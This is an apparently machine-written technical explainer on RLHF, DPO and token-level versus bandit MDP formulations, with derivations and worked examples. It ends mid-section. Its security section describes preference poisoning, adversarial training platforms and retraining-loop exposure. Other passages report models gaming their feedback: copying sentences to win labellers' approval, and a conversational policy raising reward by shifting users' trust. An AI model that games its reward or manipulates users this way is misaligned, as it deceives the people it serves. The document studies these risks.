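# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a Markov decision process, and the security of its feedback loop

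## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise but hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good joke, for example, but most people can say which of two attempts they prefer. RLHF collects many such choices, fits a scoring function to them, and adjusts the model so that its answers score higher.

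The model writes answers, people judge them, and training on these judgements changes the model, which then writes the next answers. Because this process is a loop, a mistake or manipulation at one step can spread to the others. How far it spreads depends on exactly how each step works.

### From a pretrained model to preference pairs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, so a language model is a policy.

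Pretraining sets the model's token probabilities by having it predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text in the style of its training data, which is different from doing what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning brings it closer to doing what users ask. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. Later stages start from this policy and penalise the model for departing from it.

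Good demonstrations are expensive, and imitation has limits. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that tone, safety and creativity rarely have a single correct response to copy, and that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. So the developer samples two responses to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The two responses and the label form a preference pair. To save reading time, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36.

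Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried marks out of ten in an early version but gave them up, even though marks would seem to carry more information than a choice between outputs. They did so partly because two good labellers would use the scale differently and partly because marks drifted as the model's output changed. Comparisons are noisy too. The contractors who labelled training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time.

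### Fitting the reward model

The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a score. Fitting it to preference pairs requires an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

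The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of winning, and one that scores 3 points higher has a chance of about 95 per cent. Chess ratings use the same idea.

Write y_w for the preferred response in a pair, y_l for the rejected one, D for the set of pairs and φ for the reward model's parameters. The reward-model loss is then

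L(φ) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l) ∼ D} [ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ].

Minimising this loss finds the scores that make the collected labels most probable. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 3, so labels that contradict a confident score strongly affect the parameters.

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so preference pairs do not show whether a response is good in absolute terms. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap in quality is large. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead assumed a 10 per cent chance that a labeller answers at random, reasoning that people slip at a constant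 rate however obvious the answer is.

A fitted reward model predicts human choices moderately well. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on data from four groups of labellers and tested it on a fifth, it predicted 69.6 per cent of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups it had trained on. Its accuracy on the new group was close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, but its scores still disagreed with about 30 per cent of that group's choices.

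### Optimising the policy

The final stage searches for a policy π that earns high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

maximise over π: E_{x ∼ D} [ E_{y ∼ π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ].

Here D stands for the prompts used in training, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

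The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained mostly on responses from the reference policy, so its scores are less reliable on other responses. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty to write positive text, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy produced strings of repeated words and exclamation marks.

Two procedures are common at this stage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, then raises the probability of choices that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The clipping rule in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes the incentive for large policy changes in any one update. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees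 on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the resulting KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log N − (N−1)/N.

PPO is the more resource-intensive of the two to train. It keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

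### The exact optimum, and direct preference optimisation

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Putting this expression into the objective for a single prompt turns it into

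β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ).

Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

The best policy reweights the reference policy's probabilities by exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the second response's probability rises to about 0.45, and at β = 0.1 it exceeds 0.999. A small β therefore makes the policy depend almost entirely on the reward model, including its errors. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

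In practice, training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment task and found that their policy still fell significantly short of it after two million sampled continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap.

The closed form cannot generate text directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the sum. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice through the policy alone. Replacing π* with a trainable policy π_θ gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

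L_DPO(θ) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l) ∼ D} [ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

This is the reward-model loss with β log( π_θ / π_ref ) in place of the score. DPO fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a stronger push for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

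DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same optimum under the Bradley-Terry model. However, DPO trains the policy directly on the preference labels, so a developer has no separate reward model to examine before policy training begins.

### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning describes its problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the standard definition. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′|s, a) for the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a distribution over starting states. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in an episode. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward to expect from there to the end:

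V^π(s) = E[ R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H) | s₁ = s ].

In problems with no fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks rewards that lie further off.

A gardener has one tomato plant. Each day the soil is either dry or moist (the state), and she decides whether to water it (the action). Watering makes the soil moist the next day, while dry soil left alone becomes moist only if it rains, with probability 0.3 (the transition). A day with moist soil adds 1 for growth, a dry day adds nothing, and watering subtracts 0.2 for effort (the reward). Watering on the last day of the season has no benefit because there is no later day for it to affect. With two days left and dry soil, watering yields 1 tomorrow minus 0.2 for effort, or 0.8, while waiting for rain yields an expected 0.3. The value of dry soil under the best policy is therefore 0.8 with two days left and zero with one.

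In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. If three soaked days in a row would rot the roots, the gardener has to add a count of consecutive soaked days to the state, alongside today's moisture. Choosing the state is part of building the model. For a language model, the state is commonly either the text so far, with the next token as the action, or only the prompt, with the whole response as a single action.

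### From robot clips to language models

RLHF in its present form began when Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning from human rankings, which researchers had studied for years, to deep neural networks. Labellers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a neural network to fit a reward function to these choices while the agent learned to maximize that reward. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on simulated robotics tasks, but the Atari results were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

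The same experiments showed why comparisons need to be collected throughout training. When the team collected them only at the start, the agent reached situations that the reward model's training data didn't cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language using OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they could change the style of its story continuations, and people preferred the results to the original model's text 86 per cent of the time. When trained to summarise news articles with 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The model had learned to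 match the labellers' judgements, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the pipeline to general instructions. Their labellers preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

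By 2026, developers use RLHF alongside other methods after pretraining. Where a program can check the output, as in mathematics and code, they train on verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. Another language model can also supply the preference labels. Wang and colleagues, whose survey now also covers verifiable rewards, name GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems that RLHF has shaped, and Liu and colleagues still treat the reward model followed by policy optimisation as the standard framework for fitting a model to human preferences. People use the name RLHF loosely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it within a wider family, preference fine-tuning, that also includes DPO and its descendants. Developers still use human judgement mainly where no automatic check exists, which is also where they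 have the least to compare a suspect label against.

### Where outside influence can enter

People and systems outside the developer's direct control touch the pipeline at five points.

- Prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who used a public test interface, with a limit of 200 per user. Whoever submits prompts has some say in which situations the training covers.

- Responses. The developer's own model usually writes them, but developers also reuse public preference datasets, which can contain text from many models. A person who adds responses to the pool shapes the choice that labellers face, even when every label is honest.

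- Labels. A labeller can be careless, biased or hostile, and deliberate corruption of this kind is preference poisoning. Since honest labellers disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, disagreement alone does not expose a false label.

- Training software. A coding error by Ziegler and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward and also of the KL penalty. The model kept writing fluent text but moved towards what labellers had instructions to rate lowest, sexually explicit material, and the researchers, who were asleep, discovered it only after the run had finished. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) demonstrates a deliberate counterpart, a training platform that alters preference data only on topics of the attacker's choosing and otherwise resembles a clean tool.

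- The retraining loop. In iterative RLHF the developer retrains the reward model on responses from the current policy, so whatever the policy has picked up helps to determine the next round of data. Speed adds to the exposure. Ziegler and colleagues, who collected labels while training ran, reported that by the time quality control had identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model.

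## The token-level decision process and the one-step alternative

A typical answer from a language model is a few hundred tokens long, and in RLHF the reward model scores it once, at the end. Reinforcement learning can treat the answer as a few hundred decisions, one per token, or as a single decision. Both descriptions are common, and *CPGD* (2025) presents them as the two standard options. They have the same best policy as long as the model writes a single response without outside input, but they lead to different ways of estimating training updates. They are no longer equivalent once a search engine or a person can add text partway through.

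### The token-level model

The token-level MDP treats each token as a decision. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, and Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, give closely matching definitions, with these components:

- State. The prompt x followed by every response token so far, s_t = (x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

- Action. The next token, y_t, from a fixed vocabulary that includes an end-of-sequence token.

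- Transition. Concatenation. Choosing y_t in state s_t leads with probability 1 to s_{t+1} = (x, y₁, …, y_t).

- Reward. Zero until the response ends, then r(x, y), the reward model's score for the whole response.

- Starting states. Prompts, which the developer draws from a training set.

- Horizon. The maximum response length, H. An episode ends at the end-of-sequence token or after H tokens, whichever comes first.

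- Discount factor. Usually γ = 1, so a reward counts in full however late it arrives.

*Hista and Numca* (2026) still uses this definition, with γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, and counts the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as part of the state.

In the token-level MDP, the prompt is only the initial state, though informal accounts of RLHF often treat prompts as the states and responses as the actions. If a user asks for a river in France and the model has so far written "The Thames", the state is the request plus those words, and the policy must still choose a next token. No prompt set contains this state, which arises only from the policy's own earlier choices. An outsider who controls the prompts therefore controls where episodes start, but the policy largely determines which states follow.

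This MDP is unusual for reinforcement learning. The Markov condition holds automatically because the state contains the whole history. The environment is deterministic, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling of tokens. The states form a tree, so each state has a single history leading to it and no episode visits the same state twice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has 2.5 billion two-token continuations. Training visits a tiny fraction of the states, and the policy has to generalise to the rest.

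In practice the reward isn't quite zero before the end, because PPO software charges the KL penalty token by token. For a response of T tokens, the reward at step t is

−β log( π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ), plus r(x, y) if t = T.

A single token's penalty is negative when the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference policy does. The penalty is a KL divergence only when averaged over the policy's own samples. Strictly, it is not an MDP reward, because it depends on the current policy as well as on the state and action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues restore the usual form by moving the π_ref part of the penalty into the reward and treating the rest as a bonus for randomness in the policy.

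Leaving out the discount is also a substantive choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that with γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens earns the same reward as a correct answer of 300. Even a mild discount of γ = 0.999 would leave the short answer with about 74 per cent of its reward and the long one with practically none.

### The contextual bandit

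The one-step model is called a contextual bandit, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of slot machines, pulls one lever at a time, and wants to learn which pays best. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information, the context, before each pull. For a language model, the prompt x is the context and therefore the state, and the whole response y is the action. The episode ends as soon as the reward r(x, y) arrives, so the horizon is 1.

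A contextual bandit can represent any preference among finished responses. It has no states for unfinished responses, so it cannot represent the value of a half-written answer, a reward for one good sentence in the middle, or a fact that the model learns while writing. The token-level MDP can represent the first two, but it needs a different transition function to represent the third, since concatenating the model's own tokens adds no outside information. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists intermediate methods, in which each action is a chunk of tokens that forms one step of reasoning.

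The usual RLHF pipeline combines the one-step and token-level models. The developer fits the reward model to whole responses, as in a bandit, and then runs PPO, which estimates a value for every partial response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call this a contradiction, but the proof below shows that it does not change the optimum.

### When part of the state is hidden

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the policy receives an observation that may leave out part of the state. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) both define RLHF as a POMDP, with the token history as the observation. The definition doesn't specify what the hidden part of the state contains. Natural candidates are the user's purpose and the labeller's frame of mind. Lambert and colleagues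 point out that preferences can shift as someone labels many examples in a row, although training treats the labels as independent.

When the model gives only one response, the developer can replace a reward that depends on hidden information with its average given the prompt, without changing the best policy. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of moles, and the answer has to address either moles in the lawn or moles on the skin. Seven in ten people who ask this mean the lawn, and three in ten mean the skin. If a useful answer gets a reward of 1 and a useless one gets 0, advice about lawns gets 0.7 on average. An ordinary MDP in which that advice always got 0.7 would have the same best policy.

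The hidden part of the state matters once the policy can learn about it and then act. If the model can ask which kind of mole the user means, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, then asking first gives a total reward of 0.9. Neither the bandit nor the single-response MDP includes the user's reply, so they can't show why asking is worthwhile. Both POMDP papers then set this possibility aside, noting that RLHF reduces to a contextual bandit when the discount factor is 1 and no further action follows the response.

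### Why the optima agree

Suppose a policy writes one response and only the finished response earns reward. Its probability for the response is the product of its token probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|s₁) · π(y₂|s₂) · … · π(y_T|s_T).

The same holds for the reference policy, so the logarithm of the ratio between them is a sum over tokens:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ).

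Now average both sides over responses from π. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two policies' responses. On the right, average each term first over the next token, with the text so far held constant. That average is the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities in state s_t. The result is the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) = E_{y ∼ π} [ Σ_t KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ].

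Write R(s_t, y_t) for the token-level reward without the penalty, which is zero until the last token and then equals r(x, y). Substituting the chain rule into the RLHF objective gives

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) = E[ Σ_t ( R(s_t, y_t) − β · KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ) ].

The left side is the bandit's objective and the right side is the token-level MDP's. They are equal for every policy, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

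The token-level policy chooses only next-token probabilities, but it can produce any distribution over responses that the bandit can choose. For any such distribution, the probability of a next token is the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far. Multiplying these next-token probabilities together for each response recovers the original distribution.

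The argument holds only if the reward is undiscounted and the policy is the only source of new text. The reward doesn't have to come at the end, because the left side is unchanged if the developer spreads the same total over the tokens.

A small example shows two routes to the same answer. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and the table gives the rewards. The bandit route applies the closed form from the previous section. Each response has reference probability ¼, so its optimal probability is exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all four responses, which is 13.826.

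| Response | Reward | exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 7.389 | 0.534 |
| ab | 0 | 1.000 | 0.072 |
| ba | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 |
| bb | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 |

The first token is a with probability 0.534 + 0.072, or 0.607 before rounding.

The token-level route works backwards from the end of the response, as the gardener did from the end of the season. It uses two equations, in which v stands for a possible next token and s′ for the state it leads to:

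V(s) = β log Σ_v π_ref(v|s) · exp( (R(s, v) + V(s′)) / β ),

π*(v|s) = π_ref(v|s) · exp( (R(s, v) + V(s′) − V(s)) / β ).

V(s) is the best achievable total from state s, including penalties, and is zero once the response has ended. *From r to Q* gives these equations in an equivalent form. Researchers call them soft Bellman equations because they replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smoother average.

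After a first token a, the two continuations have rewards 2 and 0. The value is log(½e² + ½) = 1.434, and the policy chooses a again with probability 0.881. After a first token b, both continuations have reward 1, so the value is 1 and the policy keeps the reference probabilities. At the start, a has weight ½e^{1.434} = 2.097 and b has weight ½e = 1.359, so the first token is a with probability 2.097/3.456 = 0.607. Multiplying the unrounded values of 0.607 and 0.881 gives 0.534 for aa, as before.

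The penalty also splits across tokens by the chain rule. The first token contributes 0.023. The second contributes 0.328 if the first was *a*, which happens with probability 0.607, and nothing otherwise. The expected total is 0.023 + 0.607 × 0.328 = 0.222, the same as the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses.

Under the reference policy, the average reward is 1 after either a or b, so judging the first token by that average gives no reason to favour either. The optimal policy favours a because it can steer towards aa on the next step. A token's value depends on what the policy will do later, and a single score for the finished response doesn't show this directly.

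### The dispute over tokens as actions

The two objectives are equal for all values of the model's parameters, so their exact gradients (the directions in which the objective rises fastest) are equal too. Developers always estimate the gradient from a sample of responses, and the dispute is about which estimate works better.

The simplest estimate treats the response as one action. The method is called REINFORCE, and it multiplies the direction that makes the response more likely by the amount by which its reward beats a baseline:

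( r(x, y) − b ) · ∇ log π(y|x).

Here b can be a running average of past rewards, and in RLHF the reward r(x, y) also includes the KL penalty. Because log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens, every token in a response gets the same credit, including the weak opening of an answer that ends well. PPO instead applies its value model to each partial response, so a token gets credit when it raises the expected reward. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but errors in the value model bias the estimate.

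Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this refinement isn't worth using in RLHF. They reason that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so the simple estimate isn't very noisy. When they varied how much PPO relied on its value model, reward was highest with the least reliance. They also found that PPO's clipping rule applied less than 5 per cent of the time.

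They then compared methods on Reddit summaries and a dialogue dataset, using models of about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging the results against reference answers. The closest test of the question compares REINFORCE, the one-step method, with what they call vanilla policy gradient, a token-level method that gives each partial response its own learned baseline. On summaries, REINFORCE beat the reference answer 70.7 per cent of the time and the token-level method 70.4 per cent. On dialogue, the figures were 37.9 and 36.4 per cent with one base model, and 55.3 and 52.3 per cent with another. The tests used 1,000 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The results are good evidence that the one-step method did at least as well as the token-level one, though the evidence that it did better is weak.

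PPO itself did much worse, winning 32.0 per cent in the last of these settings. Its answers there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE. Answers that short suggest the training run went wrong in some more specific way, so the large gap is little evidence about the effect of treating tokens as actions. The strongest results came from drawing several responses to each prompt and giving each one a baseline equal to the average score of the others. With four responses per prompt, this method won 64.1 per cent in the same setting. It also needs no value model, which saves considerable memory. The study used no human judges and did not examine what happens when a policy exploits errors in the reward model.

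Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) argue for the token-level model in *DPO Meets PPO*. Their theoretical argument considers a search for the best response of length H, with A possible tokens at each step. With only a score for each complete response, the search may have to try all A^H of them. With a score for each token, it can identify where a response went wrong and rule out every other response that begins the same way. It then needs at most A^min(ξ+1, H) tries, where ξ is small if a strong language model would give the best response a fairly high probability. With two tokens, ten steps and ξ = 1, the maximum falls from 1,024 tries to 4.

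The saving comes from extra information, not from the choice of model. The searcher in the second case receives true token scores, which human labellers in ordinary RLHF don't supply. Zhong and colleagues instead take their token scores from a policy trained with DPO. An experiment can settle whether such scores help training, but what they mean is a separate question.

Zhong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these token scores plus a small reward for the whole response. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, the model won 27.0 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length, against 19.5 per cent for ordinary PPO. The method matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. The most informative test held the total reward for each response constant and changed only its timing. The win rate fell to 21.1 per cent when all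 the reward came at the final token, and to 23.8 per cent when it came at the end of each sentence.

By the proof above, these three versions have the same optimal policy, so the difference in results must come from how closely a limited training run approaches it. This also explains how both studies can be right. Ahmadian and colleagues found that modelling partial responses adds little when the only real score arrives at the end, while Zhong and colleagues found that it helps when an informative signal arrives earlier. In their appendix, Zhong and colleagues agree with Ahmadian and colleagues that, for a single uninterrupted response, choosing it all at once and choosing it token by token are equally powerful.

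Later work has mostly strengthened the argument for the one-step view, but has not settled the question. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) examines group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The paper argues that the usual MDP reduces to a contextual bandit, and that GRPO then amounts to a version of filtered fine-tuning, in which the model generates answers and learns to imitate the good ones. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that the total reward for a response is enough to estimate the gradient correctly on average, even if true token rewards exist. Such an estimate can still be too noisy to learn from quickly, a problem that token rewards address.

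When training reuses a response sampled from a slightly older version of the policy, it should weight the response by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios for the individual tokens, but PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports the objection that this is only a heuristic when the reward is given for the whole response. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) defends the token-level method in part, on the grounds that it is a first-order approximation to the whole-response version. If each of 100 tokens becomes 0.1 per cent more likely, the true ratio for the response is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. At 1 per cent each, the figures are 2.70 and 2.00. The approximation is therefore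 safe for small updates but gets worse as responses lengthen.

Assigning credit to individual tokens is still an open problem in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes whole-response REINFORCE as simple and scalable but notes that a single final reward leaves it unclear which tokens were responsible. For a single response, the bandit model adequately describes what RLHF optimises, but the token-level MDP is still useful for explaining how training optimises it and where training goes wrong.

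### Tools and conversations

The equivalence fails when the model can call a tool. If it sends a query to a search engine and reads the results before continuing, the next state depends on text that the policy didn't write, so the transition is random given the policy's action. Zhong and colleagues use a two-step example to show how much this can matter. Whatever the policy does first, the environment moves to one of two states with equal probability, and the second action earns 1 if it matches the state. A policy that observes the state before choosing its second action can earn 1 every time, while one that commits to both actions in advance earns 0.5 on average, whichever actions it chooses.

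Suppose that in the two-token example a tool now supplies the first token, a or b with equal probability, and the policy writes only the second. The chain rule step of the proof still works, because the tool's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel from the ratio. The proof breaks at the next step, which assumes that the policy can produce any distribution over the two tokens. The closed form still gives a first token of a probability 0.607, but the tool fixes that probability at 0.5. The optimal policy follows a with a second a with probability 0.881, so aa has a probability of 0.440 instead of 0.534.

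DPO relies on the closed form, so it has the same problem. Zhong and colleagues' derivation contains an extra term for the gap between the value the policy could expect at each step and the value of the state it reached. This term vanishes when transitions are deterministic, but with a tool it differs between two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't cancel. In the example, aa earns 1 more than ba, so under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer it 73 per cent of the time. Putting the optimal policy into DPO's formula gives 64 per cent, because the formula leaves out the part of aa's advantage that came from the tool. The remedy is to keep the token-level equations and average over the possible next states. *ShiQ* (2025), which trains language models with equations of this kind, notes that its results generally hold for random transitions.

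Tools also let outsiders control part of the transition function, which the single-response model does not allow. For example, whoever writes the pages that a search engine returns can influence which states the policy reaches without altering a prompt, a label or the reward model.

In a conversation, a person is in the same position, because the user's next message becomes part of the next state. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that the natural unit is the turn, with the situation at the start of the turn as the state and a complete reply as the action. This keeps the convenience of whole-response actions, restores a sequence of decisions, and makes it easier to credit the right turn. A developer can instead keep the bandit, using the conversation so far as the context and scoring each reply separately. The question about moles is then rewarded only for that reply, which a labeller sees contains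 no advice, even though asking it is the best first move over two turns.

A user is harder to model as part of the environment than a search engine, because what they write next depends on their memory, patience and trust in the model, none of which appears in the text. A conversation should therefore be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The model's output also affects these hidden qualities, so a policy that earns reward over several turns can increase its reward by changing them.

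## What a preference between whole responses says about single tokens

Suppose a labeller compares two 200-token answers about how to boil an egg and picks the first. That answer may have given a better cooking time, used a friendlier tone, or avoided a silly joke at the end. The label records only the choice, so training has to work out which of the 200 tokens deserve credit for it, which is called the credit assignment problem. Many comparisons narrow the possibilities. If answers with the right cooking time keep winning whatever their tone, the cooking time probably matters. But even unlimited comparisons can't fully determine the reward for each token, because very different token rewards can produce exactly the same choices.

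### From rewards to Q-functions and back

The soft Bellman equations in the previous section gave V(s), the best achievable total from a partial response s. A Q-function gives the corresponding figure for each possible next token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues define the optimal soft Q-function as

Q(s, v) = R(s, v) + β log π_ref(v|s) + V(s′),

where v is again the next token and s′ the text after adding it. The soft Bellman equations then become

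V(s) = β log Σ_v exp( Q(s, v) / β ),

π*(v|s) = exp( (Q(s, v) − V(s)) / β ).

The second equation is a softmax, the formula that language models use to turn their raw outputs (logits) into token probabilities. The optimal policy's logits are therefore its Q-values divided by β.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that token-level rewards and optimal Q-functions match one to one. To get from rewards to Q-values, start with the last token of every possible response. Nothing follows it, so V(s′) is zero and the definition gives Q directly. The Q-values give V for the texts one token shorter, and the calculation continues back to the prompt. To return from Q-values to rewards, compute V from the first soft Bellman equation and solve the definition for R:

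R(s, v) = Q(s, v) − β log π_ref(v|s) − V(s′).

The proof relies on the tree structure of the token-level MDP. Each step only adds to the text, so each value can be calculated backward from values already known. Earlier results of this kind required a discount factor below 1, which RLHF does not normally use.

The match is between rewards and Q-values, and a policy contains less information than its Q-values. Adding 5 to every logit in one state leaves the token probabilities unchanged but changes the Q-values, and so the rewards that the formula returns. The same policy is therefore optimal for many different token rewards.

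### DPO as a sum over tokens

Taking the logarithm of the policy equation and substituting the definition of Q gives

β log( π*(v|s) / π_ref(v|s) ) = R(s, v) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right side is the token's advantage, which is its immediate reward plus the change in what the policy can expect afterwards. When we add this up over a response, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value at the prompt remains:

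Σ_t R(s_t, y_t) = V(x) + Σ_t β log( π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ).

In the two-token example, the value is 1.240 at the prompt and 1.434 after a first token *a*. For the response *aa*, the first token's term is 1.434 − 1.240 = 0.194 and the second's is 2 − 1.434 = 0.566. These terms and the initial value sum to 2, the reward for *aa*. For *ba*, the terms are −0.240 and 0, which sum with the initial value to its reward of 1.

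V(x) equals the β log Z(x) of the one-step derivation, and it cancels in the same way when two responses share a prompt. Replacing π* with a trainable policy π_θ gives the token-level DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E [ log σ( Σ_t β log( π_θ(y_{w,t}|s_{w,t}) / π_ref(y_{w,t}|s_{w,t}) ) − Σ_t β log( π_θ(y_{l,t}|s_{l,t}) / π_ref(y_{l,t}|s_{l,t}) ) ) ].

This is the earlier DPO loss with each response's log-ratio written as a sum over its tokens. The token-level derivation adds an interpretation of each term but doesn't change the algorithm or the data.

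A single pair gives little information about individual tokens. Its gradient pushes every token of the preferred response up and every token of the rejected response down, all with equal weight. The only exact exception is a shared opening, where the pushes cancel. If the pair is *aa* and *ab*, the update therefore concerns only the second token, whereas if the pair is *aa* and *ba*, it affects both positions. Any finer division of credit has to come from patterns across many pairs and from the way the network generalises.

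### What preferences leave undetermined

A potential function Φ assigns a number to every partial response, and zero to every finished one. Potential-based reward shaping uses it to change the token rewards:

R′(s, v) = R(s, v) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

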